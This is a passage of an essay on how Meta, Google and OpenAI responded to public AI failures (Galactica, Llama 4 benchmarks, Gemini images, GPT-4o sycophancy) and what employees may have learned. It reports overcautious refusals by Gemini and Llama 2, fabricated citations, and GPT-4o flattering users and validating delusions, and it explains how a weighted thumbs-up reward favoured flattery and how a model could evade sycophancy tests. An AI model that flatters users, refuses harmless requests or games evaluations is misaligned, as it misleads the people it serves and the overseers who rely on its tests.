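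Taylor also gave a technical cause for the false citations. His team had raised the model's temperature to 0.7 for the demo, which made it choose less probable words more often. This improved the prose but made the citations less accurate. He was defending his own work, and a lower temperature wouldn't have removed every error. Still, a postmortem would have included this explanation and been more useful to other developers than an argument about who had misused the demo.

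The reason the demo came down is still unclear. LeCun said the team was distraught and decided to take it down. Pineau said Meta withdrew it so that people would not be "misled into using it". Taylor told Lambert that people would be shocked if they knew "the true reasons", but he wasn't sure he was free to discuss them. Outsiders can't tell whether senior managers ordered the withdrawal or the team chose it, and employees would learn quite different things from each.

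These accounts are direct evidence of what Taylor learned from the failure, but only indirect evidence of what he learned from LeCun's reaction. He agreed with LeCun that the critics had exaggerated, but he might have thought so even without LeCun's influence, because he was the target of much of the criticism.

LeCun's account seems to have become simpler over time. In 2022 he conceded that some critics had been informative and said his colleagues had chosen to withdraw the demo. In 2024, according to Naik, he named Marcus, Black and the software engineer Grady Booch as the people who had killed Galactica.

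### Did Galactica change how Meta released Llama?

Meta released Llama, its next large language model, in February 2023, and researchers had to fill out a form to get it. Asked why, LeCun replied that the last time Meta had made a language model available to everyone, "people threw vitriol at our face" and said it would destroy the fabric of society. He was connecting the form to Galactica, but in an irritable reply on social media, and other people at Meta may have had other reasons for requiring it.

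Pineau told VentureBeat that Meta had "probably misjudged" what people would expect of Galactica. Meta had meant the demo as a low-key research release, but users treated it as a product. She said that Meta had since learned to publish a guide to responsible use with its models, and that if she were releasing Galactica again, "we would just manage the release". On her account, Meta needed to explain its models better, whereas on LeCun's it needed to protect itself from hostile outsiders. Either lesson could justify a form, but only Pineau's gives staff something to do differently when they write the announcement.

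The backlash also ended a follow-up project. Thomas Scialom, another of Galactica's researchers, recalled in Latent Space's *Training Llama 2, 3 & 4* that he had been working on a version that followed instructions inside Overleaf, an online editor for scientific papers. It could find a relevant citation or swap two columns in a table. He said it worked very well, but Meta never released it publicly because of the backlash. The work still had some value, since it was Meta's first project to collect human judgments for this kind of post-training, and Scialom went on to lead Llama 2.

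Most other claims about Galactica's influence are inferences. Fortune (2023) called it "no coincidence" that Meta had said little about putting generative AI into Facebook or Instagram in the months after the withdrawal. Llama 2 was also very cautious, and users complained that it would refuse to "kill" a computer process because killing is bad. In SuperDataScience's *Llama 2, Toolformer and BLOOM* (2023), Scialom said he preferred a model that was too safe to the opposite, and confirmed that Meta had held back one size of Llama 2 mainly because it scored worse on safety. His explanation was that a company can't control how people modify a model once it has published the weights (the numbers that make up the model), so this caution may not have come from Galactica.

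Galactica's effect on Meta's later releases is hard to isolate because ChatGPT came out two weeks after the demo was taken down. Scialom recalled that Meta's leaders suddenly wanted their own ChatGPT as soon as possible. A separate group in Paris was already building the first Llama while he worked on Galactica's successor. Galactica may have made Meta more careful about how it released models, while ChatGPT made it hurry to release them. The application form didn't limit Llama to researchers for long, because someone leaked the weights within a week.

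### Llama 4

Meta's next big embarrassment over a language model came in April 2025, when it released Llama 4. Many outside testers could not reproduce the scores Meta had published on standard benchmarks, according to Briefly's *Yann LeCun*. The dispute was about whether Meta's employees had described the model honestly, not about how the model behaved, as it had been with Galactica.

As he was leaving Meta to start his own company, LeCun told the Financial Times that Llama 4's results "were fudged a little bit", because the team had used different versions of the model for different benchmarks. In the interview, which The Decoder relayed in *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, he said that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was "really upset" and "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved in this". LeCun said Zuckerberg then sidelined the whole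 generative AI organisation.

Meta's side is harder to find. Ahmad Al-Dahle, a Meta executive, had earlier blamed the mismatched results on differences between the cloud services running the model, according to Particle News' *Yann LeCun Says Meta "Fudged" Llama 4 Benchmarks*, a brief news summary. This could explain why the same version of a model does worse for outsiders than for Meta, but it wouldn't answer LeCun's charge that Meta had used different versions.

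LeCun was well placed to hear what had happened, but he isn't a neutral witness. He said he had had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models since the first Llama, and he considered them a dead end on the way to superintelligence. According to SiliconANGLE's *Yann LeCun's exit highlights tensions in Meta's shifting AI strategy* (2025), Meta had also recently made him report to Alexandr Wang, the 28-year-old founder of the data company Scale AI, instead of to its chief product officer. LeCun thought Wang was inexperienced. His account of Zuckerberg's reaction may be accurate, but it needs support from someone who worked on Llama 4 and has less of a quarrel with the company.

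Meta's reorganisation is better documented than Zuckerberg's feelings. In June 2025, Meta hired Wang as part of a deal worth about $14 billion and put him in charge of a new lab for its most advanced models. The benchmark dispute and Llama 4's disappointing performance may each have contributed. VnExpress' *AI godfather Yann LeCun calls Meta billionaire AI chief Alexandr Wang 'inexperienced'* mentions both the accusations and Zuckerberg's frustration with Llama's progress.

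### Defending a team and giving up on it

LeCun's defence of Galactica could have taught researchers at Meta that he would stand by them when strangers insulted their work. People who expect such support are probably more willing to try something risky. But anyone at Meta who privately agreed with Black about the invented citations had just seen the chief scientist attack people for publicising them, and might well have kept quiet.

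Meta employees probably learned more from what happened to the Galactica team afterwards than from the tweets. Taylor went on to head Meta's reasoning team, and Scialom led work on Llama 2. Their colleagues could see that a humiliating public failure hadn't ended anyone's career, just as Tay hadn't ended Lili Cheng's at Microsoft.

If LeCun's account is right, Zuckerberg taught employees close to the opposite after Llama 4. Some severity may have been justified. Deliberately picking whichever version scores best on each test, without saying so, is not an honest mistake, and Reason's just culture doesn't protect it. But a just culture also requires leaders to find out who did what. According to LeCun, Zuckerberg lost confidence in everyone involved and sidelined an entire organisation, which presumably included people who had never touched the benchmarks. Windows Central reported that LeCun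 also blamed the poor launch on pressure from Zuckerberg to develop AI too quickly. If so, employees saw Zuckerberg punish them for a failure he had helped cause.

The lesson would also depend on what employees thought had upset him. They had a strong reason to report the next results honestly if it was the misleading scores, but a reason to hide bad results more carefully if it was the weak model or the embarrassment of getting caught. LeCun said that many people had left and that others would follow, but he didn't say which lesson they had drawn. Meta was also offering researchers at rival companies as much as $100 million to join, so some of its existing staff may have concluded that it valued those researchers more than them.

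## What did Google change after Gemini's image failure?

In February 2024, after Gemini drew Vikings and Nazis as people of colour, Google's leaders apologised, switched off the chatbot's pictures of people and promised their staff five kinds of change. Unlike LeCun, who had accused the public of misusing Galactica, they did not blame users. Three months later, when Google Search also failed embarrassingly, Google's leaders sounded quite different.

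### Two causes

Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people about three weeks after launching its image feature. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024), Prabhakar Raghavan, the senior vice president over Search, explained what had gone wrong. Because Google has users all over the world, it had tuned the feature to show a range of people when someone asked for football players or a person walking a dog. But the tuning made no exception for requests where a range was plainly wrong, such as those about a particular historical setting. The model had also become "way more cautious than we intended" over time, and refused harmless requests as if they were sensitive.

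This is a fairly good second story in Allspaw's sense, because each step would have seemed reasonable to the people who took it. But Raghavan didn't explain why Gemini so often thwarted requests for pictures of white people, as Michigan Public (2024) reported. "Over time" is also an odd phrase for a feature three weeks old. If he meant the months of development, testers had a chance to notice the change. He promised extensive testing before the feature came back, but didn't mention any before its launch.

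Google co-founder Sergey Brin told an audience in San Francisco that "we definitely messed up" and that it was "mostly due to not thorough testing", according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) in *Sergey Brin, who ‘kind of came out of retirement’*. Bloomberg's sources, cited by SiliconANGLE (2024), similarly said that Google had approved the generation of pictures of people only after several internal reviews, but hadn't tested all the ways the feature might produce unexpected results.

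No company could test every possible prompt, but Vikings are not an obscure subject, and users found the fault in less than three weeks. The reviewers may have concentrated on dangers Google already knew about, such as the violent images, sexually explicit images and depictions of real people that Raghavan listed.

Brin also played the failure down a little, saying that any text model, including ChatGPT and Grok, would produce "some pretty weird things" if you tested it deeply. He admitted that Google still didn't know why its own model "leans left in many cases". The admission was honest, but it means Google began promising to fix the failure before it had fully explained it.

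### Pichai's memo

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, wrote to all staff on 27 February. By then, Google's parent company, Alphabet, had lost about $90 billion in market value, and the technology blogger Ben Thompson had called for Pichai to resign. Albergotti (2024) published the full memo in *Google CEO calls AI tool's controversial responses 'completely unacceptable'*, and Google confirmed that it was genuine.

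Pichai began by addressing "problematic text and image responses", which covered more than Raghavan's explanation did. Users had also caught Gemini equating Elon Musk's influence on society with Adolf Hitler's. Pichai wrote that some responses had offended users and shown bias, which he called "completely unacceptable", and that "we got it wrong". He named no employee or team, and his "we" included himself. He also gave no cause, so staff had to read Raghavan's post to find one.

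Google's CEO, Sundar Pichai, reassured employees that teams were working around the clock and had already made substantial improvements. He told them that "no AI is perfect" and that Google would review what had happened. The company does not appear to have published the result of that review.

In a memo to the whole company, Pichai promised structural changes, new product guidelines, a better launch process, stronger evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), and technical recommendations. He didn't name an owner or a deadline for any of these. Google's handbook for engineers requires an owner for every action that comes out of a postmortem. The memo wasn't a postmortem, but employees who knew the handbook may have noticed the missing owners. Pichai ended by urging everyone to build on Google's recent technical successes.

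Employees could learn either care or fear from the memo's phrase "completely unacceptable," depending on what they think they should do about it. The phrase makes clear that the pictures should be taken seriously, but not which engineering decision was wrong. That was a particular problem here because Google's diversity tuning and the model's excessive caution both came from efforts to avoid offensive output. A careful engineer would respond to the memo by testing historical prompts, but a frightened one might block them all, and the model would then refuse harmless requests even more often.

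Leaders' comments about the people involved were more reassuring. At a staff meeting that Business Today (2024) described in April, Raghavan, a senior executive, told employees directly that the failure wasn't a case of someone "slacking off", which is close to the blameless principle.

Raghavan also praised the Gemini teams for going from 100 hours a week to 120 to correct the image tool. A 120-hour week leaves less than seven hours a day for sleep and everything else. Schein would expect employees to notice that Raghavan praised an exhausting rescue. It would have been more useful to praise anyone who had asked for another week of testing before the launch, if anyone did.

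Raghavan said the teams had fixed roughly 80% of the issues in 10 days. In early March, Brin had said Gemini should be "at least 80% better", but only on "the test cases that we've covered". Such a figure depends on which cases Google chose, and its earlier choices had just proved inadequate. Google didn't let Gemini generate pictures of people again until August, so it evidently didn't think 80% was enough.

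### What became of the five promises?

Pichai announced the structural changes in April, in a note to staff that Google published as *Building for our AI future*. He moved the Responsible AI teams from Google Research into Google DeepMind, the division that builds the models. Other responsibility teams had recently joined the central Trust and Safety team, where Google was investing more in testing. He said these moves created "clearer responsibility and accountability at every level".

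Pichai didn't mention the image failure in the note. He said the changes as a whole would "simplify decisions and help us work better and faster", and that they continued a year of reorganisation, so Google might have moved the teams even without the failure. He also told employees that Google was a business and not a place to "fight over disruptive issues or debate politics". He didn't connect this to Gemini, but an employee who thought the pictures raised a political question could have taken it as a reason to say nothing.

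A good argument for moving safety staff closer to the people who build models is that they can object before a design is finished. An anonymous former employee, in a story that Mammoth Times republished, said Google had lacked any "forcing function" to make product teams work with the fairness team. The two had different leaders, so a product team could refuse when reviewers asked to test its work. If that account is right, putting them in the same division might help, but safety staff would then answer to an organisation whose success depends on releasing models.

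In the same note, Pichai said Google was standardising its launch requirements for AI features and spending more on red-teaming. A requirement that applies to every team would address the former employee's complaint if nobody can waive it when a launch is late. Pichai didn't describe the requirements, so outsiders can't tell whether a product team could still refuse to follow them.

Google published new guidelines for Gemini's behaviour on 25 July, according to Axios' *Google lays out behavior code for Gemini chatbot* (2024). Google's *Our approach to the Gemini app* explains how the chatbot should handle awkward requests. If asked whether North or South Dakota is better, Gemini should say that people disagree and offer a range of views. This gives employees a standard to judge the model by before complaints arrive, which AI postmortems had lacked. But the worked examples all concern text,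 and none would help a tester judge a picture of a medieval king. Google also warned that odd prompts may produce odd or offensive answers, and that "Gemini is what you make it". The warning is fair because users enjoy provoking chatbots, but it also gives Google a way to blame them for the next failure.

Google began letting Gemini generate pictures of people again on 28 August, about six months after the pause, according to Axios' *Google updates Gemini's AI image creator and resumes generating people* (2024). The feature returned with a new image model, Imagen 3, and was at first available only to paying customers, in English. Google's *New in Gemini* credits improved evaluation sets, red-teaming, clear product principles and unspecified technical improvements. Google published no error rate, so we don't know how much more accurate the pictures had become. The six-month wait is better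 evidence that Google took the problem seriously than anything in the memo, because Google had to go without the feature and employees could see that it did.

| Promise | What followed | Can outsiders verify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Structural changes | Responsible AI teams moved in April 2024 | Yes, but not that the failure caused the move |
| Product guidelines | Google published guidelines for Gemini in July | Partly, since internal guidelines may differ |
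| Launch processes | Pichai said Google was standardising its requirements | No |
| Evaluations and red-teaming | Google reported more of both and waited six months to restore pictures of people | Partly, since the delay is public but the test results aren't |
| Technical recommendations | Google mentioned technical improvements in August | No |

Employees could also look at Google's safety staffing, which changed little. Three days after the memo, Bloomberg's *Google Trims Jobs in Trust and Safety* (2024) reported that Google was cutting fewer than 10 jobs, or under 4%, from a trust and safety team of about 250. None of those jobs belonged to people working directly on Gemini. Google said the cuts were part of a long-planned reorganisation that would eventually let it add trust and safety roles.

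The timing of the cuts was still poor. That same week, a Google leader had emailed trust and safety employees to ask for volunteers to stand by over the weekend for "rapid adversarial testing". A team that loses colleagues while its leaders ask for weekend volunteers may well doubt that testing is a priority, even if the cuts are small.

### A culture of fear?

Several former employees blamed Google's culture for the failure. They told The Free Press that the company put diversity ahead of excellence, and one recalled "policing my own actions and language" every day (Block and Reingold, *Google’s Woke AI Wasn’t a Mistake. We Know. We Were There*, 2024). Hot Air's *Former Google Insiders* (2024) quotes one of them, Shaun Maguire, whose first thought on seeing the pictures was "Here we go again". Maguire put his name to his criticism, which counts in his favour. But his reaction shows that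 he already held this view of Google before the failure, so he can't have learned it from Pichai's response.

Pirate Wires' *Google's Culture of Fear*, citing interviews with unnamed employees, alleges that Google knew before the launch that its approach to diversity was making Gemini worse. That would be a much more serious failure than the insufficient testing Brin cited, because it would mean that Google released the feature despite knowing about the fault. Anonymous interviews in a publication that calls Google's diversity culture "clownish" can't establish this, though an internal test report or a named witness could.

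Critics said people committed to diversity had so much power at Google that nobody dared contradict them, but the former employee in the Mammoth Times story described fairness reviewers whom product teams could ignore. Both accounts could be partly true, since a company can have strict norms about how staff talk and weak control over what they launch. TheWrap's *Inside the Crisis at Google* suggests that culture-war explanations overstate how organised Google is. Albergotti similarly thought that nobody had set out to make Gemini draw a female pope, and that Google had made technical errors while trying to reduce bias.

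Fear may still have kept some people quiet. A tester who noticed the strange pictures before launch might well have worried that complaining would sound hostile to diversity, much as Detert and Edmondson's interviewees thought some true remarks were inappropriate. But this explanation won't be convincing unless such a tester comes forward. In a first-person essay in Big Technology, a writer describes nearly getting shouted out of a session at Google and says people there can no longer ask questions they once could. That account is evidence about some discussions at Google, and only indirectly about Gemini.

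Bloomberg's sources also said that some of the people responsible for making Google's AI safe had felt disempowered over the previous year, as the company released products faster to keep up with OpenAI. All of these complaints concern the period before Pichai's memo, so they don't show whether his phrase "completely unacceptable" made anyone more careful or more afraid.

### Rocks and glue

In his February post, Raghavan recommended Google Search for reliable information, because Gemini would make mistakes. In May, Google began showing AI Overviews, summaries written by a language model, at the top of its search results in the United States. Users soon found one that recommended eating at least one rock a day and another that suggested putting glue in pizza.

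Liz Reid, the head of Search, explained the errors in a post that Google (2024) published on 30 May. Hardly anyone had asked how many rocks to eat, and one of the few web pages on the subject was a satirical article republished by a geological software company, which the system summarised accurately. The suggestion to use glue came from a joke on a discussion forum. Reid said Google had made more than a dozen changes, including better detection of nonsensical questions and less use of forum posts where they could mislead people.

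Her account was more informative than Pichai's memo but also more defensive. She pointed out that many of the worst screenshots were fakes, and that some people seemed to be trying to produce errors. She also wrote that Google had found policy violations on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries with an AI Overview. She defined violations as harmful, obscene or otherwise prohibited content, so the figure doesn't measure how often the summaries were wrong. On accuracy, she said only that AI Overviews did about as well as an older search feature.

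Reid spoke to employees about it at a companywide meeting shortly afterwards. CNBC obtained a recording, and EMEA Tribune (2024) reprinted its story. She said Google should take risks thoughtfully and not "hold back features just because there might be occasional problems". She also said it should act with urgency, test extensively when it found new problems, and accept that it wouldn't find everything. She thanked the teams that had worked on the corrections, gave staff a link for reporting bugs, and asked them to report both small and big ones.

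Pichai's and Reid's messages can be reconciled. Pichai had also admitted that no AI is perfect, and Reid had also called for more red-teaming. Gemini failed on ordinary requests that any tester might have tried, whereas almost nobody asks about eating rocks. A sensible company could find the first kind of mistake unacceptable and the second tolerable, but neither leader explained that distinction to staff, so employees had to work it out themselves.

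Employees could have drawn a more cynical conclusion from what Google did. It withdrew pictures of people for six months but kept AI Overviews running with restrictions, even though advice to eat rocks could injure someone, unlike a picture of a Black Viking. Google may have thought it needed AI in Search to compete with OpenAI and Microsoft but could do without the pictures. Another explanation is that the pictures caused a political row and a fall in the share price. Either explanation would teach employees that a failure is unacceptable when it harms the company more than fixing it does.

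Reid's speech was probably better than Pichai's memo at encouraging people to report problems, because she asked for reports and thanked the people who had dealt with them. But she was asking about problems in a product Google had already released. An employee worried about occasional problems in the next product would have heard that such problems are no reason to hold a feature back, and might have kept quiet.

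### Fewer reviews and fewer embarrassments

By late 2025, Google had become much more successful and had dropped some of its checks. Kantrowitz (2025) reports in *How Google Pulled Off Its Stunning, Rapid-Fire AI Turnaround* that Reid's team simplified a review process that had become arduous and sometimes unnecessary. "Lots of processes and lots of reviews just didn't happen anymore," an unnamed employee said. "And things shipped." Pichai joined product and model reviews and added a smaller version of Google's annual launch process, run in six-week sprints.

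Dropping the reviews may have improved the launch process if they were useless, but most people wouldn't have expected it from the February memo. The employee didn't say which reviews had stopped, and those reviews may have had nothing to do with safety. Google (2025) said that its research on risks informed its launch evaluations and that it considered responsibility throughout development, but these statements are too general to show what a team must do before launching a product.

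Kantrowitz also reports that Google made fewer mistakes in 2025, none as embarrassing as AI Overviews' advice to eat rocks, and that insiders credited Pichai's tone after the 2024 failures. This is the closest thing to evidence of what employees learned from his "completely unacceptable" memo, and it suggests they learned to be more careful. The evidence is indirect, because Kantrowitz was summarising the views of unnamed people long after the memo, when Google's recovery was being celebrated. Better models could explain the improvement just as well, and Pichai's tone didn't prevent the AI Overviews errors three months after the memo.

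As a more concrete sign that morale had changed, the same employee said that nobody asked about layoffs "for the first time in three years" at a recent meeting of a 1,000-person team in San Francisco. So many of Pichai's readers were probably already worried about their jobs when he wrote his memo, and a sentence about unacceptable work may have frightened them more than it would have in 2025.

Gemini had 900 million regular users by May 2026, more than double the number a year earlier, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Google is starting to win the AI race* (2026). Employees who watched Google cut reviews and then prosper could reasonably conclude that the reviews had been a waste of time. They may be right, but Dillon and Tinsley's participants also thought well of managers who were merely lucky. A rare fault in Gemini would also now reach more than twice as many people as a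 year earlier.

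## Did OpenAI keep the lessons of the sycophantic GPT-4o update?

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it flatter people excessively. The company withdrew the update within days, admitted that some of its testers had doubts about it, and promised that such doubts could stop future launches. That promise was more specific than any in Pichai's memo, so it is easier to compare with what OpenAI did next.

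### A week in April

OpenAI began rolling out the update on 24 April and finished the next day, when Altman announced on Twitter that it had "improved both intelligence and personality". Users soon shared examples of the new personality. Willison's favourite, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), is a plan to sell "shit on a stick", which ChatGPT called "genius". Fortune reported that when another user claimed to be both a god and a prophet, ChatGPT replied, "That's incredibly powerful". This example is more serious because a person having a psychotic episode might make the same claim.

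Altman conceded that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the model "too sycophant-y and annoying", as quoted in Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman pulls the plug on ChatGPT-4o's sycophantic update*. Engineers changed the system prompt late on Sunday to reduce the flattery, and on Monday 28 April they began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about a day.

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was short. OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Willison called the post "relatively thin". On 2 May the company published a much longer report, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). In a post with the same title, Willison (2025) was "delighted" and compared OpenAI's report to a good postmortem on an outage.

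### How an extra reward can favour flattery

In the long report, OpenAI explained how it uses reward signals in post-training. The model writes answers to many prompts, several signals score them, and the training process makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The model's behaviour depends on which signals the engineers choose and how much weight they give each one.

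For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. These ratings are useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people sometimes prefer an answer because it agrees with them. OpenAI believed that this and the other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check".

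For example, suppose a user asks whether to spend their savings on a bad business idea, and the model writes one honest answer and one flattering one. The main reward is higher for the honest answer, but users are more likely to give the flattering one a thumbs-up.

| | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Main reward | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Thumbs reward | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Total if thumbs count for 20% | 0.70 | 0.66 |
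| Total if thumbs count for 30% | 0.65 | 0.69 |

If *w* is the weight on the thumbs reward, each answer's total is (1 − *w*) × main reward + *w* × thumbs reward. The flattering answer gets the higher total once *w* passes 25%. Engineers can cause this without deciding that flattery is good, by giving slightly too much weight to a signal that is helpful in most cases. Training then repeats the mistake over a huge number of prompts.

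The update also included changes to ChatGPT's memory of past conversations and to the freshness of its data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they may have made the model sycophantic. In the invented example, two changes that each moved 15% of the weight towards what users like would look harmless when engineers tested them separately, but together they would move 30%, which would be enough for the flattering answer to win.

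### Why the tests didn't stop it

OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which check a model's personality and its answers to fixed sets of questions on subjects such as maths and coding. The results generally looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to decide on launches measured sycophancy, even though its Model Spec, a published description of how its models should behave, already discouraged flattery. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

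The company also gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of people using the old one. The users liked the new version, but the comparison was a poor check on the new reward because it relied partly on thumbs-up clicks, which the model had been trained to earn. If those clicks were a misleading guide to quality in training, they would be misleading in the comparison too.

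The remaining check was what OpenAI informally called "vibe checks", in which it paid people to talk to the model. Some of them thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI chose to trust the favourable numbers instead. Willison considered this the biggest mistake.

### A postmortem that includes the decision

OpenAI called the launch decision "the wrong call" and said it should have paid closer attention to the testers. Employees who had doubted the update could now read that they had been right. Most of the other companies' explanations don't cover the choice to launch. Anthropic's postmortem four months later had more technical detail, but the bugs it described did not involve a comparable decision to ignore a warning.

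OpenAI named nobody, as one would expect in a blameless postmortem, but it didn't say which role or committee made the decision either. "We decided" could mean an engineer, the head of ChatGPT or Altman. The company also didn't say who was responsible for keeping its promises or by when, or how often the model gave sycophantic answers before and after the rollback.

The promises were still fairly specific:

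- OpenAI would formally treat behaviour problems, including deception and personality, as reasons to block a launch.
- It would block launches on testers' impressions or rough measurements even if users seemed happy.
- It would add sycophancy tests to its launch process.
- In some cases, it would let volunteers try a model before release.
- It would announce even subtle updates and describe their known limitations.

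The second of these is the most demanding, because it lets a tester's concerns outweigh good metrics. Outsiders can check whether OpenAI publishes release notes, but they can't easily tell when it has decided against a launch.

Other critics wanted OpenAI to question its aims as well as its tests. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz argued that the company was "optimizing for engagement", according to Semafor's *ChatGPT’s latest model ‘noticeably more sycophantic’* (2025). If he was right, a sycophancy test would catch the worst results of that goal, but OpenAI would still be pursuing it.

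### What employees told reporters

The fullest account of the decision is *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. It reports that engineers made many versions of the update and called the eventual winner HH. Four employees said that users in the comparison test preferred HH's answers and were more likely to return to it daily. Nick Turley, who oversaw the update as head of ChatGPT, told the reporters that in early 2023 OpenAI had begun tracking how often people used the product, and that this was controversial among colleagues who had previously cared more about impressive research.

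In its report, OpenAI listed "usage patterns" among the things such tests generally measure, and it explained the launch by saying that users who tried the model liked it. It did not say that people also came back more often, a result that makes the decision look more commercial. The two results are hard to separate, though, since people tend to return to a product they like.

OpenAI wrote that its testers hadn't "explicitly flagged" sycophancy and that some were more worried about a change in tone and style. But three employees told the Times that the Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy in HH. Both accounts could be true if the team used the word in Slack but not in its formal assessment. OpenAI also acknowledged that staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. People who had used the channel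 might reasonably have felt that the public report made their warning sound vaguer than it was.

Some warnings were older. A Wall Street Journal article, reposted in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025), reported that OpenAI had long trained GPT-4o on which of two answers users preferred, using millions of comparisons a day. Staff called the method LUPO, for "local user preference optimization". People who worked on the model said some colleagues had warned that relying too heavily on such signals could make it unsafe. The thumbs signal may therefore have worsened an existing tendency rather than created one, which would fit Altman's remark that the last couple of updates had been sycophantic.

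### The version OpenAI went back to

The rollback is the earliest reason to doubt that OpenAI had learned the lesson. The company restored a version from late March called GG, which it described as having "more balanced" behaviour. But GG was one of the two updates Altman had just called too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI didn't want to go back further because GG was better than its predecessors at maths, science and coding.

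This was probably the right choice for the first day or two, since engineers needed a version they knew would run reliably. It is harder to defend for the following months. In May the company promised that a bad personality could block a launch despite good scores. At the time, GPT-4o was running on a version that the company had kept partly for its scores, even though its chief executive disliked the personality. GPT-4o remained ChatGPT's default model until August, and the Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. We can't tell from these cases how many people would have had a crisis anyway.

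In the spring, OpenAI declared a "code orange", an internal alert, over sycophancy and assigned more people and resources to the problem, according to the Journal article that Low reposted. The company also said it had adjusted its training so that user feedback would not influence future models too much.

### Later measurements

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 with a system card, a document describing the model's safety tests, in which it claimed "significant advances" in "minimizing sycophancy." On a fixed set of prompts, the new default model did nearly three times as well as the latest GPT-4o. In preliminary tests on real conversations, the rate of sycophantic answers fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. OpenAI had built the sycophancy test it had been missing and published the results with a major launch, as it had promised.

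These are large improvements, but OpenAI designed and ran the tests itself. A model can also learn to avoid the kind of flattery that tests detect while still steering people towards what they want to hear, which would be harder for users to notice.

Outside researchers found progress on a related problem, how OpenAI's models respond to users in mental distress. Stanford psychiatrists and the charity Common Sense Media found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. An MIT lab also found a significant improvement in simulated crises, but GPT-5 still responded poorly when users described feeling addicted to chatbots.

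In October, OpenAI added an evaluation for emotional reliance. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reported that an update had led to 65–80% fewer answers that fell short of the company's standards in sensitive conversations. OpenAI used other language models to grade the answers in its baseline safety tests. In a sample of conversations, its researchers also found that 0.15% of users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, that would be about 1.2 million people.

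None of these figures shows that a sycophancy test could stop a launch. The closest later evidence is OpenAI's description of a "blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use" for GPT-6 Astra. That process was part of its protection against harmful hacking by the model, so we can't infer from it whether OpenAI would block a model that was merely too agreeable.

### Users ask for GPT-4o back

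When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users were distraught. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a user who said, in a post with 10,000 upvotes, that GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. Within days, Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying customers. He said OpenAI had "for sure underestimated" how much people valued some of the old model's qualities, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism*. He later told reporters the company had "totally screwed up" parts of the launch (Roytburg, 2025, *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*).

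OpenAI had already admitted, in a statement Willison quoted, that GPT-4o sometimes "fell short in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency". By restoring a model with a known behaviour problem because users wanted it, the company seemed to be repeating its April mistake.

There were better reasons than that to restore GPT-4o, though. People who had come to depend on it lost it without warning, which could have harmed them. They also asked for it in their own words, which is much better evidence of what they wanted than a thumbs-up on a single answer. OpenAI restricted it to paying customers and kept the less sycophantic model as the default for everyone else. Still, OpenAI had promised to block launches over behaviour, so I would have expected it to explain publicly why GPT-4o was safe enough to bring back, or to set a date for removing it.

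In October, Altman said that some users loved the model and that it "was causing some users harm that they really didn't want".

OpenAI finally removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that newer models had the warmth people had missed and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure was low partly because OpenAI required users to pay at least $20 a month and select the model from a submenu for each new chat.

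OpenAI's announcement that it was retiring GPT-4o didn't mention harm. But people briefed on the decision told the Wall Street Journal, in a story carried by To Vima, that officials had said in internal meetings that they were retiring the model partly because they had found its potential for harm difficult to contain. Lawyers for families suing OpenAI claimed that their lawsuits had pushed the company to act. If so, it would have had an obvious reason to say less in public. Employees who heard both explanations could see that the company had been more candid with them than with its customers.

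### Pressure to grow

By autumn, OpenAI's leaders were worried that the safer ChatGPT was less popular. In October, Turley declared another "Code Orange". He told all employees that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new version wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. His message linked to a memo with a goal of increasing daily active users 5% by the end of the year.

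OpenAI had some reason to be careful with a target for daily users. In a month-long study of 981 people that it ran with MIT, those who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely or distressed people may use chatbots more, so this doesn't prove that heavy use causes harm. The company could also meet its target without increasing heavy use, by attracting people who ask one cooking question a day. Hannah Wong, a spokesperson, said OpenAI looked at whether people returned because that showed ChatGPT was useful.

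In December, Altman declared a "code red" and told staff to put improving ChatGPT ahead of side projects. Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive, described this to Nolan (2025) as "a way of forcing company focus". According to the Journal article that Low reposted, Altman called in his memo for "better use of user signals" and said OpenAI should be at the top of LM Arena, a public leaderboard where people choose between two models' answers.

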